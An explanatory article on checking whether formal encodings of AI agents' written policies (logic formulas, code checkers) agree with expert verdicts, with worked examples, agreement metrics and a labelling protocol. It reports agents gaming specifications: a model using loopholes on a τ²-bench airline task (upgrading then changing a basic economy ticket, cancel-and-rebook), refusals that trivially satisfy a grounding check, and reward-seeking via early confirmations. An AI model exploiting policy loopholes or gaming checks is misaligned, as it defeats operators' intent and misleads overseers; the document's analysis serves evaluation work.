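# Validating formal policy encodings against human judgments of agent compliance

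## What a formal policy encoding is and what it means to validate one

Companies that use AI agents, for instance to handle returns in an online shop, usually give them a policy written in prose that sets out what the agent may do, what it must refuse and which steps have to come first. An agent is a language model that can call tools, which are functions that look up an order, issue a refund or change a booking. A busy agent produces more conversations than anyone can read, so some developers and researchers translate the policy into formal rules, such as logical formulas or code, and have a program test each of the agent's runs against them. The formal version is called an encoding of the policy. The program is called a checker, and it returns a verdict of violation or no violation for every run.

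Validating an encoding means testing whether the checker's verdicts agree with those of experts who apply the written policy to the same runs. The checker may flag a run that the experts consider compliant (a false violation) or pass one that they consider a breach (a missed violation). Even a bug-free checker can make both errors, because the written policy may have been translated incorrectly into formal rules.

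### The confirmation rule as a formula

A small rule from customer service shows the parts. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which an agent serves customers, played by another language model, in a mock online shop and a mock airline. The agent receives a written policy for each business. In the shop, the agent has to "list the action detail and obtain explicit user confirmation (yes) to proceed" before taking "consequential actions that update the database", which the policy lists in brackets as cancel, modify, return and exchange. The airline's policy contains nearly the same sentence but lists different actions.

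The benchmark's scoring does not test this rule. It compares the final database with the one correct outcome and checks the agent's replies for required facts. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent that issues a return without asking can therefore still get a full score. They also note that judging whether an agent followed the rules often requires domain experts, whose judgments are slower and noisier than the database comparison they used instead.

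To check the rule directly, a program needs a record of what happened. The full record of one run, with all messages, tool calls and tool results, is a trajectory. The part of it that the checker reads is the log, and the log can be much thinner than the trajectory. For the moment, let it contain everything. The rule then becomes

G (write → P confirm)

or in words: always, if write, then earlier confirm. The notation is linear temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events. "Write" and "confirm" are atomic propositions, basic statements that are true or false at each position in the log. The arrow is the ordinary "if … then" of logic, and it demands nothing at positions where the agent writes nothing. P stands for "at some earlier position" and G ("globally") for "at every position". A trajectory satisfies the formula when every change to the database has a confirmation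 somewhere before it. A trajectory in which the agent changes nothing satisfies it too.

To apply the formula, an encoder must first decide when "write" and "confirm" are true. The event mapping is the procedure that decides this from the log. For the shop's agent, "write" is true wherever the agent calls one of the seven tools that alter the database. Even a proposition this simple requires the encoder to make choices. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a compiler that turns written policies into checks on tool calls. The compiler attaches the airline sentence from the successor benchmark τ²-bench to six tools, including those for cancelling a reservation and sending a compensation certificate. The bracket in the original airline policy mentions neither. Including them is a sensible interpretation, since the sentence covers "any actions that update the booking database".

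"Confirm" is harder because people agree in many ways and the mapping has to detect agreement in free text. A developer could search for the word "yes", have a language model classify each message, or make the agent log confirmations through a dedicated tool. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which uses formal rules to block agents' actions on τ²-bench, deals with a similar problem in its airline rules, which extract the customer's stated reason for cancelling from the conversation. For the confirmation rule, suppose "confirm" is true at any customer message that agrees to a change the agent has just proposed.

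### Three trajectories

A customer wants to exchange a desk lamp. The agent names the order, the new lamp, the payment method and a price difference of $12, and asks whether to go ahead. The customer says yes, and the agent makes exactly that exchange. The formula holds, and an expert would almost certainly not object.

In a variation called the waiver, the customer opens the conversation with "do whatever is needed, don't ask me". The agent picks the lamp that fits the customer's description, makes the exchange, and then reports it. The opening message does not answer any proposal, so "confirm" is never true and the checker flags the run.

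An expert could reasonably flag this case or let it pass. The policy asks the agent to list the details and get an explicit yes, the agent did neither, and the text makes no exception for customers who would rather not be bothered. The shop may also have its own reasons for insisting, since it allows only one exchange per order and a mistaken one is hard to correct. But someone who thinks the rule is there to protect customers from unwanted changes could say that this customer consented explicitly and in advance. The strict reading seems to fit the wording better, though if the shop's experts settle on the other reading, the checker has produced a false violation.

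In the remaining case, the price switch, the agent quotes $12 and the customer says yes. The agent then submits a different lamp, which costs $40. The log contains a write and an earlier confirmation, so the checker passes the run. An expert would almost certainly call it a violation, because the agent never described the exchange it made and the customer had agreed to a different one. This is a missed violation, and a plausible one. When Yao and colleagues reviewed 36 failed shop runs by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, they attributed about 55% of the failures to wrong tool arguments or wrong information given to the customer, including miscalculated totals.

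The formula fails on the price switch because it keeps the fact that a confirmation occurred and drops what the confirmation was about. For the same reason, one yes at the start of a long conversation covers every later change. The obvious repair gives both propositions an argument x, the details of the change:

G ∀x (write(x) → P confirm(x))

where ∀x means "for every x". *LEANGUARD* (2026), a rule system for tool-using agents, has a shop rule of this kind, under which the customer must have confirmed the exact exchange that the agent proposes to make. The formula still omits the duty to list the details. *PolicyGuard* (2026), whose verifier is itself a language-model agent, keeps the listing and the yes together as a single requirement.

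Adding the argument x shifts much of the difficulty to the event mapping, which must now extract an order, an item, a payment method and a price from a chat and match them with a tool call. In τ-bench, the exchange tool does not take a price as an argument. It calculates the price difference from the catalogue and stores it with the order, so a mapping that compares only the customer's words with the tool's arguments will miss a misquoted price.

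### Two published forms of encoding

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write rules in a first-order version of linear temporal logic, which means that a formula can range over items such as files or order numbers. Their log is a sequence of tool calls, each with its name, arguments, result and position. Customer messages are not part of it, so the confirmation rule would only work if the system recorded each confirmation as a tool call. The language also lacks an operator for the past. The rule has to look forward instead:

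¬write W confirm

This reads "no write until confirm". The sign ¬ means "not", and W, the weak until, also accepts runs in which neither a confirmation nor a write ever occurs. This formula accepts the same runs as the earlier G (write → P confirm), as long as each proposition is true only at the position of its own call.

*AgentLTL* has a built-in predicate, Before(a, b), which compares the order of the first calls to two tools and is false if either call is missing. Before(confirm, write) therefore doesn't correctly encode the rule that confirmation must come before a write. It flags every conversation in which the customer only asks a question and the agent rightly changes nothing.

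Elkoussy and Perez combine the verdicts on individual constraints into a compliance score. Each constraint carries a weight, and the score is

C = 1 − (total weight of the violated constraints) / (total weight of all constraints)

With the confirmation rule at weight 4 and two other rules at weight 3, a run that breaks only the confirmation rule scores 0.6. If the confirmation rule's weight is lowered to 1, the same run scores about 0.86. The logic does not determine the weights. Elkoussy and Perez give a constraint on the overall order of calls a weight of 4 and a constraint on exact arguments a weight of 1, so that one arithmetic slip early in a run does not drag down the whole score. That suits their benchmark of procedures on synthetic arithmetic tools. In a shop, the price switch is an error in the arguments, so even if a formula caught it, these weights would penalize it only a quarter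 as much as calling tools in the wrong order.

*SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) encodes its rules as ordinary code. The benchmark covers seven customer-service domains with 167 tools and over 900 test cases. The first version of the paper, *AgentOrca* (2025), explains the design. The designers write each constraint twice, in prose for the agent and in code for the checker. To book a driving test, for example, an applicant must be at least 16 and must have passed the knowledge test. The checker evaluates both conditions and records a violation if the agent books while either one fails. It also compares the final database with the one that a program enforcing the rules would have produced. A third check uses a graph of required steps to catch agents that guessed correctly without looking anything up. A run must pass all three checks.

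Li and colleagues call this code an oracle, a source of answers that the evaluation treats as correct. This is defensible within a benchmark, because the same people wrote the prose and the code and can declare the code authoritative. But the agent sees only the prose, so where the two differ, it loses marks for following its instructions. A company whose prose policy came first, and binds its staff as well as its agents, cannot simply declare that the code is right. Li and colleagues also concede in the first version of the paper that their constraints are mainly ones that a program can implement and track, which probably excludes judging whether a customer's consent was "explicit".

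### Verifying a checker and validating an encoding

People who call a checker "correct" may have any of three questions in mind:

- Computation: does the checker report a violation exactly when the log, read through the event mapping, fails to satisfy the formula?
- Consistency: can a trajectory satisfy all the formulas at once?
- Agreement: does the checker report a violation exactly when an expert, reading the whole trajectory against the written policy, would find one?

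Validating an encoding means answering the question of agreement. The other two questions concern only the encoding and its checker, so someone who has never read the written policy could answer them.

*LEANGUARD* answers the question of computation about as well as anyone can. It defines what policies in its language mean separately from the program that evaluates them, and proves that the program returns true for exactly the histories that satisfy the policy under that definition. Lean, a system for machine-checked mathematics, verifies the proofs whenever a developer builds a policy. This removes a source of error, but a proof of this kind for the plain formula G (write → P confirm) would also guarantee that the checker accepts the price switch every time.

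Formulas can also conflict with each other. For example, one might require the agent to complete every exchange a customer requests, while another forbids exchanges the customer hasn't confirmed. If a customer requests an exchange but never confirms it, the agent can't comply with both. Automated solvers can search for such conflicts, but formulas that don't conflict can still misstate the policy.

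*AgentLTL* contains an example of correct computation without agreement. To catch answers that the model produced from memory, one of its constraints requires every file path, identifier or number in an agent's final answer to appear in an earlier tool result. An agent that declines to answer satisfies this constraint trivially because it mentions no such items. When Elkoussy and Perez told models to answer only from retrieved evidence, most of the improvement they measured in the larger models came from refusals. They also had a language model judge whether the tool results supported the answers. It judged 6.4% of the answers to be supported, while 20.9% satisfied the formula. A language model is not an expert on a written policy, but this gap and the refusals both suggest that the definition, which the evaluator applied correctly, was too loose for its purpose.

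Some tests come closer to measuring agreement but still fall short. For a case study on the τ²-bench airline policy, *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) had a language model compile the policy into 16 rules that deny certain tool calls. The rules gave the expected verdict on 32 of 33 hand-written tests. The expected verdicts came from a reference set of rules that people had audited by hand. That is a better standard than the compiler's own output, but it is still a set of rules. If it omitted the waiver or the price switch, the compiled rules could omit them too and get the same score.

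The distinction matters in practice because developers use the verdicts for several purposes at once. Elkoussy and Perez use one specification to score finished runs, block tool calls before they execute and train models, and they present this as a way to keep evaluation, deployment and training consistent. A mistake in the specification then affects all three. The plain confirmation formula would rank an agent that collects a yes and then submits the wrong lamp above one that honours a customer's waiver. If used to block tool calls, it would delay the customer who asked for no questions and let the $40 exchange through.

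Training may be the most worrying of these uses, since it pushes the agent towards whatever the encoding rewards. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with the compliance score as half of its reward. Its average score on their benchmark rose from 0.56 to 0.78, and its share of correct answers rose from 13% to 57%. They had generated the constraints from known correct solutions, which left little room for the rules to differ from what was intended. Under the plain confirmation formula, a model could earn the same reward by getting the customer to say yes to something early in the conversation. Elkoussy and Perez say they do not address how errors in the constraints affect scores and training signals.

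## False violations, missed violations and the unit of comparison

Suppose the shop has 1,000 trajectories, each with a verdict from the checker and a reference verdict, which is the judgment its experts settled on after resolving any disagreements among themselves. Both verdicts concern the confirmation rule only. Every trajectory then falls into one of four cells:

| | Experts: violation | Experts: compliant | Total |
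|---|---|---|---|
| Checker flags | 70 | 30 (false violations) | 100 |
| Checker passes | 30 (missed violations) | 870 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The numbers are fictitious. Write a for the violations the checker flags (70), b for the false violations (30), c for the missed violations (30), d for the compliant trajectories it passes (870) and N for the total. The usual measures are:

- Precision, the share of flagged trajectories that are violations: a / (a + b) = 70 / 100 = 70%
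- Recall, the share of violations that the checker flags: a / (a + c) = 70 / 100 = 70%
- False-violation rate, the share of compliant trajectories that the checker flags: b / (b + d) = 30 / 900 ≈ 3.3%
- Raw agreement: (a + d) / N = 940 / 1,000 = 94%

The 94% looks good, but a checker that never flags anything would reach 90% here, because 900 of the 1,000 trajectories are compliant. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

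κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the two sides gave their verdicts independently, each finding violations at its own rate. Both sides call 10% of trajectories violations, so p_e = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and κ = 0.12 / 0.18 ≈ 0.67. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the checker that never flags anything.

Raw agreement and kappa can rank two comparisons in opposite orders. In *Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026), a language model sorted pairs of an instruction and an agent run into three classes. It matched the human labels on 81.9% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.695. Its raw agreement was twelve percentage points lower than that of the shop's checker, but its kappa was slightly higher because chance agreement on the paper's labels was only about 41%.

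Researchers also use these names differently. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) reports 100% precision for a monitor because none of the 50 harmless dialogues in each case study triggered an alarm. In the terms above, that is a false-violation rate of zero. The two definitions agree when there are no false alarms. But the shop's checker, which does not flag 870 of the 900 compliant trajectories, would score 96.7% by that method, while its precision is 70%.

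### Matching totals

The table shows a violation rate of 10% for both the checker and the experts, even though three in ten of the checker's flags are wrong and it misses three in ten violations. Matching rates therefore don't show that the encoding is accurate.

Equal totals do not validate an encoding, because they only mean that there are as many false violations as missed ones. If the checker and the experts each mark 100 of 1,000 trajectories as violations, they could have anything from none to all 100 in common. With none in common, raw agreement is still 80%. With ten in common, the verdicts match no better than chance. Unequal totals can reveal a bad encoding, because a checker that flags 200 trajectories when the experts find 100 violations must be wrong about at least 100 of them.

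Two versions of a real guard show the same effect. Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, trained a language model to judge an agent's tool calls against a policy, once with a fixed collection of attack strategies and once with a growing one. Each version wrongly blocked nine of 152 compliant runs from unfamiliar scenarios, but the two sets of nine had only seven runs in common.

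### Trajectories to which the rule applies

The confirmation rule only restricts an agent that changes the database. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 trajectories contain a write. The other 850 satisfy the formula automatically and the experts pass them too, so all 60 disagreements fall among the 150:

| | Experts: violation | Experts: compliant |
|---|---|---|
| Checker flags | 70 | 30 |
| Checker passes | 30 | 20 |

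Agreement where the rule applies is 90 / 150 = 60%. The encoding and the human judges each label two-thirds of these trajectories as violations, so chance alone would produce 56% agreement, and kappa drops from 0.67 to 0.10. Precision and recall are still 70%, since neither formula contains d, but they now look much worse against a crude baseline. A program that flagged every trajectory with a write would have a precision of 67% and a recall of 100%. The encoding's precision is only three percentage points higher, and it misses 30 violations that this program would catch.

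Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, builds this distinction into the formulas. Each rule has a condition ρ and an obligation χ:

φ = G ∀x (ρ(x) → χ(x))

App = F ∃x ρ(x)

Viol = ¬φ

F means "at some position" and ∃x means "for some x". A rule applies to a run if its condition ρ holds at least once, and the agent violates it if ρ holds at some position where the obligation χ does not. For the confirmation rule, ρ is "write" and χ is "P confirm".

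For each of 20 rules, Huang counted the runs where the rule applied and the runs where the agent broke it, using 456 published runs of a telecom agent from τ²-bench. One rule forbids the agent to restore a phone line after a record has shown that the line's contract has ended. The agent broke it in 30 runs, which is 6.6% of all runs but 94% of the 32 runs in which such a record came up. Another rule, on checking a customer's data usage before selling more data, applied in 181 runs, and the agent never broke it. Huang's own checker produced these counts, so they depend on how it encodes the rules. Validating the encoding would require the same two counts from experts.

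By Huang's figures, summed over all 20 rules, the rule applied in 3,923 of 9,120 pairs of a rule and a run, or 43%. Tan and colleagues found something similar with skills, which are reusable instruction documents for agents. Only 39% to 46% of the instructions applied in benchmark runs. If a comparison counts every pair, the rule therefore doesn't apply in more than half of them, and a checker can get those right just by reporting no violation.

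The number of applicable runs depends on how the encoder writes the rule. Huang also gives a backward-looking version of the phone-line rule, under which an agent that restores a line must not have seen earlier that its contract had ended. The same runs violate both versions, but the backward-looking one applies whenever the agent restores a line, which seems to happen in 83 runs, judging by the count for another rule about restorations. On that count, the share of applicable runs with a violation falls from 94% to 36%. Either condition for when the rule applies is defensible, but the shop should choose one from the written policy before it looks at any verdicts.

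Experts and the checker may also disagree about whether a rule applies, so it helps to record applicability separately from the verdict. Tan and colleagues use the labels "not covered", "pass" and "fail". If a skill requires Excel formulas for calculated values, a run in which the agent calculates nothing is "not covered", which is neither a pass nor a fail. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) uses yes, no and "N/A", and notes that N/A covers both rules that do not apply and rules whose outcome is unclear from the record. A monitor can ignore an inapplicable rule, but a person may need to review an unclear one. In validation results, unclear cases are best given their own row, because if the checker passes them by default, they would otherwise look like trajectories it judged correctly.

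Restricting the comparison to runs where the rule applies can also show whether a checker does more than notice that the relevant tool was used. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) had a language model check 300 stored runs against a rule forbidding emails to addresses the user had never mentioned. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that a violating run gets a higher suspicion score than a compliant one, and 0.5 is chance. The model scored 0.84 when it read a prose summary of each run and 0.59 when it read the full run. Among the 122 runs in which the agent used a send tool, the summaries still led by 0.205, so most of the overall gap of 0.25 did not depend on runs without any email.

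### Whole runs, single rules and single steps

Real policies contain more than one rule. Pitis and colleagues estimate that New York City's MyCity chatbot was subject to over 2,000. The simplest approach is to give each run one verdict, which is "violation" if the agent broke any rule.

When verdicts are compared by run, a checker can be right for the wrong reason. In the price-switch example, the plain confirmation formula passes the $40 exchange. Suppose the shop also limits each order to one exchange, and the formula for that limit mistakenly counts failed tool calls. The agent's first call timed out, so the checker counts two exchanges and flags the run. The experts also call the run a violation, so the run-level table records a correct verdict. Separate tables for the two rules would show a missed violation of the confirmation rule and a false violation of the exchange limit. Repairing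 the exchange formula would even lower run-level recall, because the checker would no longer flag the run.

A run-level figure also does not measure how many of the broken rules a checker found. For example, *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system detected at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained any.

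A single rule that the agent breaks in almost every run can make run-level verdicts useless. In Huang's telecom runs, a formatting rule forbids prose and a tool call in the same message, and the agent broke it in 452 of 456 runs. With that rule included, a program that flagged every run would agree with Huang's checker on at least 99% of them. Huang left the rule out of the main count, which reduced the number of flagged runs to 338. Those runs contained 540 violations, counting each rule at most once per run.

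Pooling all the pairs in one table does not solve the problem either, because a few rules dominate it. Three of Huang's rules, all about troubleshooting steps, account for 342 of the 540 violated pairs. A checker that missed all 30 of the forbidden line restorations but caught every other violation would still have a pooled recall of 94%. In *SOCpilot* (2026), which tests language models' proposed responses to security incidents, two approval rules account for every violation in the main experiment, so a recall figure for the whole policy would not measure how well a checker detects violations of the other rules. Each rule needs its own four-cell table and its own count of applicable trajectories. Nagarajan and colleagues compute their scores rule by rule and then average them, which gives a rare rule the same weight as a common one. However, the score for a rare rule will be imprecise if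 the sample contains only a few violations of it.

Comparing single steps would show a developer exactly where a checker goes wrong, but some violations do not belong to any one step. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 per purchase without approval and $250 per day. The agent makes three purchases of $90. Each is within the purchase limit, so a step-level comparison on that limit would show perfect agreement, but the agent has spent $270 and broken the daily limit. An expert could mark the last purchase as the violation, but only because it came last. Omissions are also hard to locate, because if an agent has to run a diagnostic after every repair and doesn't, there is no step to mark.

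Step-level error rates also look deceptively small. If a checker wrongly flags each compliant step with probability p, and its errors are independent, it will flag a compliant run of n steps with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a guard wrongly flags each compliant call with probability p, and these errors are independent, the chance that it flags a compliant run of n calls at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 3.3% and n = 15, that chance is about 40%. Shang and colleagues give the formula as an illustration and don't assume that real errors are independent. But on a benchmark whose runs averaged about 15 calls, their guard wrongly flagged 12 of 18 compliant runs.

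They also scored another guard model, PolicyGuard-4B, on the same test runs in two ways. It judged 92% of calls correctly when it assessed each call separately, and 82% of runs correctly when it assessed a summary of the whole run. Its error rates were nearly the same in both cases, with recall of 66% for calls and 67% for runs, and false-violation rates of 2.4% and 2.6%. Accuracy was lower for runs because half of them were violations, compared with about 17% of calls (calculated from these figures).

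The shop can make all these comparisons if it asks its experts for slightly more than a verdict. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, requires its judge to cite at least one tool call for every violation it finds, along with the clause that the call violates and a short reason. With labels like these, the shop can compare by run, by rule and, where a violation can be tied to a specific step, by step.

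### What each kind of error costs

Whether 70% precision and 70% recall are good enough depends on what the shop does with the verdicts. If a missed violation does K times as much harm as a false one, the total harm, measured in false violations, is b + K × c.

When a checker blocks tool calls, a stricter threshold trades missed violations for false ones. Shang and colleagues tested their guard on 535 violating and 535 compliant runs, under two blocking rules. When the guard blocked only the calls it rated most serious, a violation got through in 44 runs and the guard wrongly blocked 40. When it blocked everything it had flagged, the numbers were 16 and 67. The stricter rule gave 28 fewer missed violations and 27 more false ones, a nearly even trade because half of the test runs were violations. At the shop's base rate of 10%, the same error rates would give about 5 fewer missed violations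 and 45 more false ones per 1,000 runs, so stricter blocking is worthwhile only if K is above roughly 9. A false violation may do little harm if the agent can ask the customer to confirm and then try again.

Ranking agents is a different matter. A checker with mediocre precision and recall can still put them in the right order, provided its error rates are similar for all of them. The share of runs it flags is

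recall × base rate + false-violation rate × (1 − base rate)

One agent breaks the rule in 10% of its runs, and the shop's checker flags 10%. Another breaks it in only 5%, but many of its customers say "don't ask me". Suppose the experts accept this as consent and the checker's false-violation rate for this agent is 10%. The checker then flags 13% of the agent's runs, so the better agent appears worse. To compare agents, the shop needs a separate table for each one.

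In training, missed violations are probably the more dangerous error, because the agent can learn to produce more of them, and the table then no longer describes its behaviour. False violations are harmful too, because they teach the agent to avoid actions the policy allows.

When audit staff read every trajectory the checker flags, its precision determines how much of that reading is wasted. At 70% precision, they read 100 trajectories to find 70 violations, which most auditors would accept. The 30 missed violations are among the 900 trajectories the checker passed, and nobody will find them unless staff read some of those too.

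One Amazon team settled the trade-off before it compared methods. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe a system that translates a written policy into logic and then tests whether a chatbot's answer follows from it. They require a "soundness" of at least 99% and only then try to maximize the share of correct answers that the system approves. Their positive class is "valid", the reverse of the convention used here. If an answer that doesn't follow from the policy counts as a violation, a wrongly approved answer is a missed violation, and

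soundness = 1 − c / N

In the strictest setting, the system approves an answer only if three separate translations of it into logic support the same claim. The published counts add up to 1,566, three times the number of test examples, presumably because the team ran the test three times. Converted, they are:

| | Not valid (violation) | Valid (compliant) |
|---|---|---|
| System rejects | 506 | 884 |
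| System approves | 13 | 163 |

Soundness is 1 − 13 / 1,566 = 99.2%. The other measures change drastically with the convention:

| Measure | "Valid" as positive | "Violation" as positive |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 92.6% | 36.4% |
| Recall | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| False-positive rate | 2.5% | 84.4% |

Amazon's strict setting catches nearly every bad answer but rejects 84% of the good ones, and it agrees with the labels on only 43% of answers. RefChecker, an existing fact-checking method in the same comparison, agrees on 76%, with 245 missed and 130 false violations. By the cost formula, the strict setting is still better than RefChecker once K exceeds about 3.3. It is better than a version of the same system that translates each answer just once (22 missed, 715 false) only if K exceeds about 19. Bayless and colleagues argue that in regulated industries a wrong approval is far worse than a wrong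 rejection, partly because the chatbot can revise a rejected answer or pass it to a person. That seems right for a chatbot that drafts answers, but much less so for an audit of finished runs, which can't be revised.

The soundness target becomes easier to meet as violations become rarer, because missed violations are measured as a share of all trajectories. The shop's checker has a soundness of 97%. To reach 99% at the same base rate, it could miss at most 10 of the 100 violations, which is a demanding standard. But if only 1% of trajectories were violations, a checker that passed everything would reach 99%. It would also approve every compliant trajectory, so the Amazon procedure would select it. A shop whose agent rarely breaks the rules should set a minimum for recall instead.

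## The expert verdict as the standard of comparison

All of these figures depend on the reference verdict. If the shop's experts change their minds about whether the waiver ("don't ask me") counts as consent, the checker's precision changes even though the encoding hasn't. So the shop has to decide whose verdict counts and how to collect it before trusting any of the numbers.

### Choosing the experts

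The person who wrote the policy knows why the confirmation rule exists, which others can't easily reconstruct. The rule may be there because a series of mistaken exchanges once cost the shop a lot of money. But authors tend to read what they meant into what they wrote, including conditions they never wrote down, and they may never have seen how customers agree to things in a chat. If the author also wrote the encoding, agreement between the author's verdict and the encoding's is weak evidence that the encoding is correct, because one misunderstanding could have produced both.

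Staff who apply the policy every day know the cases that come up, such as customers who don't want to be asked questions, and they know which exceptions a supervisor will approve. They also have habits that can depart from the written policy. If they stopped reading order details back to regular customers years ago, they will probably pass an agent that skips the same step, even though the agent received only the written policy.

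Trained annotators know only the policy and whatever guidelines the shop gives them, which puts them in roughly the agent's position. This is a weakness when a case depends on business context, but it makes their disagreements informative. If several careful readers can't agree on what a sentence requires, the agent could hardly have known either. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had nine graduate students label 931 runs of smartphone agents as successes or failures. Students can probably judge whether an agent completed a phone task, but it is harder for an outsider to judge whether a customer's consent was explicit enough for a particular shop.

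A verdict's authority depends on the expert's role as well as her knowledge. The shop's returns manager can settle the waiver because the company has put her in charge of the policy, and its staff would have to follow her ruling. It seems best to have staff or trained annotators label the runs and send the cases they can't settle to the policy's owner, who doesn't have to be its author.

### A labelling protocol

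The shop could collect its labels as follows:

1. Each expert gets the whole trajectory and the written policy, without the formulas.
2. Nobody shows the experts the checker's verdict.
3. The experts answer one question per rule, such as "Did the agent break the confirmation rule in this run?"
4. They choose between "violation", "compliant", "does not apply" and "cannot tell". For a violation, they name the clause and, where possible, the step.
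5. Two experts label every run without seeing each other's answers.
6. Where they differ, the policy's owner decides. The shop keeps both original labels, the final verdict and the reason for it.

Experts need the whole trajectory for cases like the price switch, where the $40 appears only in the tool results. An expert who read only the chat would see a price quoted and accepted, and would make the same mistake as the checker. Experts should not see the checker's verdict, because an expert who knows the checker flagged a run will read it looking for a violation, and any resulting agreement is weak evidence about the encoding.

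An expert may answer "cannot tell" because the record is incomplete, for example if a tool result is missing, or because the policy supports both verdicts. The shop should ask its experts to say which, since a fuller record would help only in the first case and the second needs a ruling on the policy.

Wang and colleagues collected two to four independent labels per run, and pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time. Since successes and failures were almost evenly split, this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.77. The annotators resolved disagreements through discussion. The shop's experts will probably agree less often, because they have to judge how the agent behaved as well as what it achieved.

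Adjudication only works if someone rules on the disagreements. In *DRIP-R*, a benchmark of ambiguous return requests (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026), pairs of annotators rated 15 conversations on scales from 1 to 5 and chose the same number 23% of the time. The annotators then discussed their ratings with an adjudicator, but about three-quarters of the disagreements ended without an explicit ruling, and for these the researchers used the higher rating. They acknowledge that this favours the more generous reading. A shop that did the same would count fewer violations and score some of the checker's correct flags as false alarms.

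The wording of the question also affects the answers. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, showed people pictures of clothing, meals and dogs, and comments from an online forum. Some participants saw a made-up rule, such as a dress code, and judged whether each item broke it. Others never saw the rule and only reported whether certain features, such as high sugar content in a meal, were present. The researchers then counted a violation if a participant had reported any of three prohibited features. Each of the four settings had 2,000 items, with 20 people per item in each condition. Participants who judged items against the rule found fewer violations in every setting, by under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and by between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs.

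A checker also derives its verdicts from separate facts, so even one with a perfect event mapping might flag more runs than experts would. Part of the gap could arise because three questions about features give a participant three chances to report one by mistake. But for 11 of the 12 features taken individually, people who judged the rule were also less likely to report the feature, so such mistakes can't explain the whole gap. The participants were online workers applying invented rules, and experts who know a real policy may behave differently.

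The shop should therefore ask whether the agent broke the rule, because the checker is supposed to reproduce that judgment. If it also wants labels for single facts, such as whether the customer confirmed, it should get them from people who aren't giving a verdict on the same run. Balagopalan and colleagues' results suggest that people see the facts differently once they have a rule to enforce.

### The text of a policy and its purpose

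Two careful experts can still disagree about a run because one applies the policy's wording and the other applies its purpose.

An expert who applies the wording can argue that the agent and the encoder had nothing else to go on. Judging the agent by an unstated purpose penalizes it for missing something nobody told it, and judging the encoding that way confuses translation errors with gaps in the policy. Verdicts based on wording are also easier to check, since the expert has to point to a clause. But the wording often doesn't settle the case. The shop's policy, for example, requires "explicit" confirmation without defining "explicit". Even clear wording can lead to a verdict that nobody in the company wants.

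An expert who judges by the rule's purpose can reply that no author foresees every case, and that the shop wrote its rule to prevent bad exchanges. An agent that follows every clause and still causes the outcome the shop wanted to prevent hasn't served the shop well. But a rule can have several purposes, and an expert who is free to choose among them can justify almost any verdict. Experts also know how the run ended, which the agent did not know when it acted.

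The waiver violates the rule's wording, but whether it violates the rule's purpose is unclear. A customer can waive a protection meant for his own benefit, but this customer did so before he knew which lamp he would get or what it would cost. If the rule protects the shop, he had no right to waive it.

An airline booking task on τ²-bench shows the opposite problem, where the policy's wording is more lenient than the answer key. The policy forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model Anthropic released in late 2025, was helping a distressed customer who wanted to fly two days later. It proposed upgrading the ticket to a higher cabin and then changing the flights. The policy allows the upgrade, and it allows flight changes on other fares. The run counted as a failure because the correct response in the answer key was a refusal.

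Anthropic has given two different accounts of this behaviour. In its launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, it called the solution "insightful (and legitimate)" but conceded that clever ways around a constraint could elsewhere count as reward hacking, in which a model games a rule or an objective. In the system card, the technical report on the model, Anthropic said the upgrade complied with the policy but led to an outcome the policy was designed to prevent. It also reported a second loophole, in which the model cancelled the ticket and booked a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification".

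The wording supports the upgrade if an expert judges each step separately. But the policy allows basic economy passengers to "change cabin without changing the flights", and an expert could object that an upgrade made only in order to change the flights doesn't fit that description. An encoder faces the same choice. Let change(r) mean that the agent changes the flights on reservation r, and basic(r) that r is a basic economy ticket at that moment. The formula

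G ∀r (change(r) → ¬basic(r))

passes the run, because the ticket is no longer basic economy when the flights change. The formula

G ∀r (change(r) → ¬P basic(r))

flags it, because the ticket was basic economy at an earlier position. It would also flag a passenger who upgraded for the legroom and then found out, in the same chat, that she had to travel a day later.

The purpose is hard to establish because the airline is fictional and has no managers to ask. A real airline might sell basic economy tickets cheaply because they are inflexible. If so, a customer who pays for the upgrade has bought the flexibility, and the airline has lost nothing. But Anthropic notes that the model sometimes planned to downgrade the ticket afterwards. If the airline refunds the price difference, the customer gets a flexible ticket at the cheap fare. An expert who applied this purpose would accept the upgrade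 alone but object to an upgrade followed by a downgrade, while the answer key rejects both.

The policy's text seems a better standard than its purpose for validating an encoding, though the purpose can guide experts where the wording supports more than one verdict. Experts can separately mark runs that comply with the wording but that the policy's owner would probably object to. These runs reveal a fault in the policy, and the fault can be easy to repair. When Anthropic tested wording that explicitly ruled out any path to a modification, the model stopped using the loopholes. If the experts had recorded the shop's equivalent of these runs as violations, the checker would have appeared to miss them, and someone would have tried to fix a checker that had applied the policy correctly.

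### Cases with no single right answer

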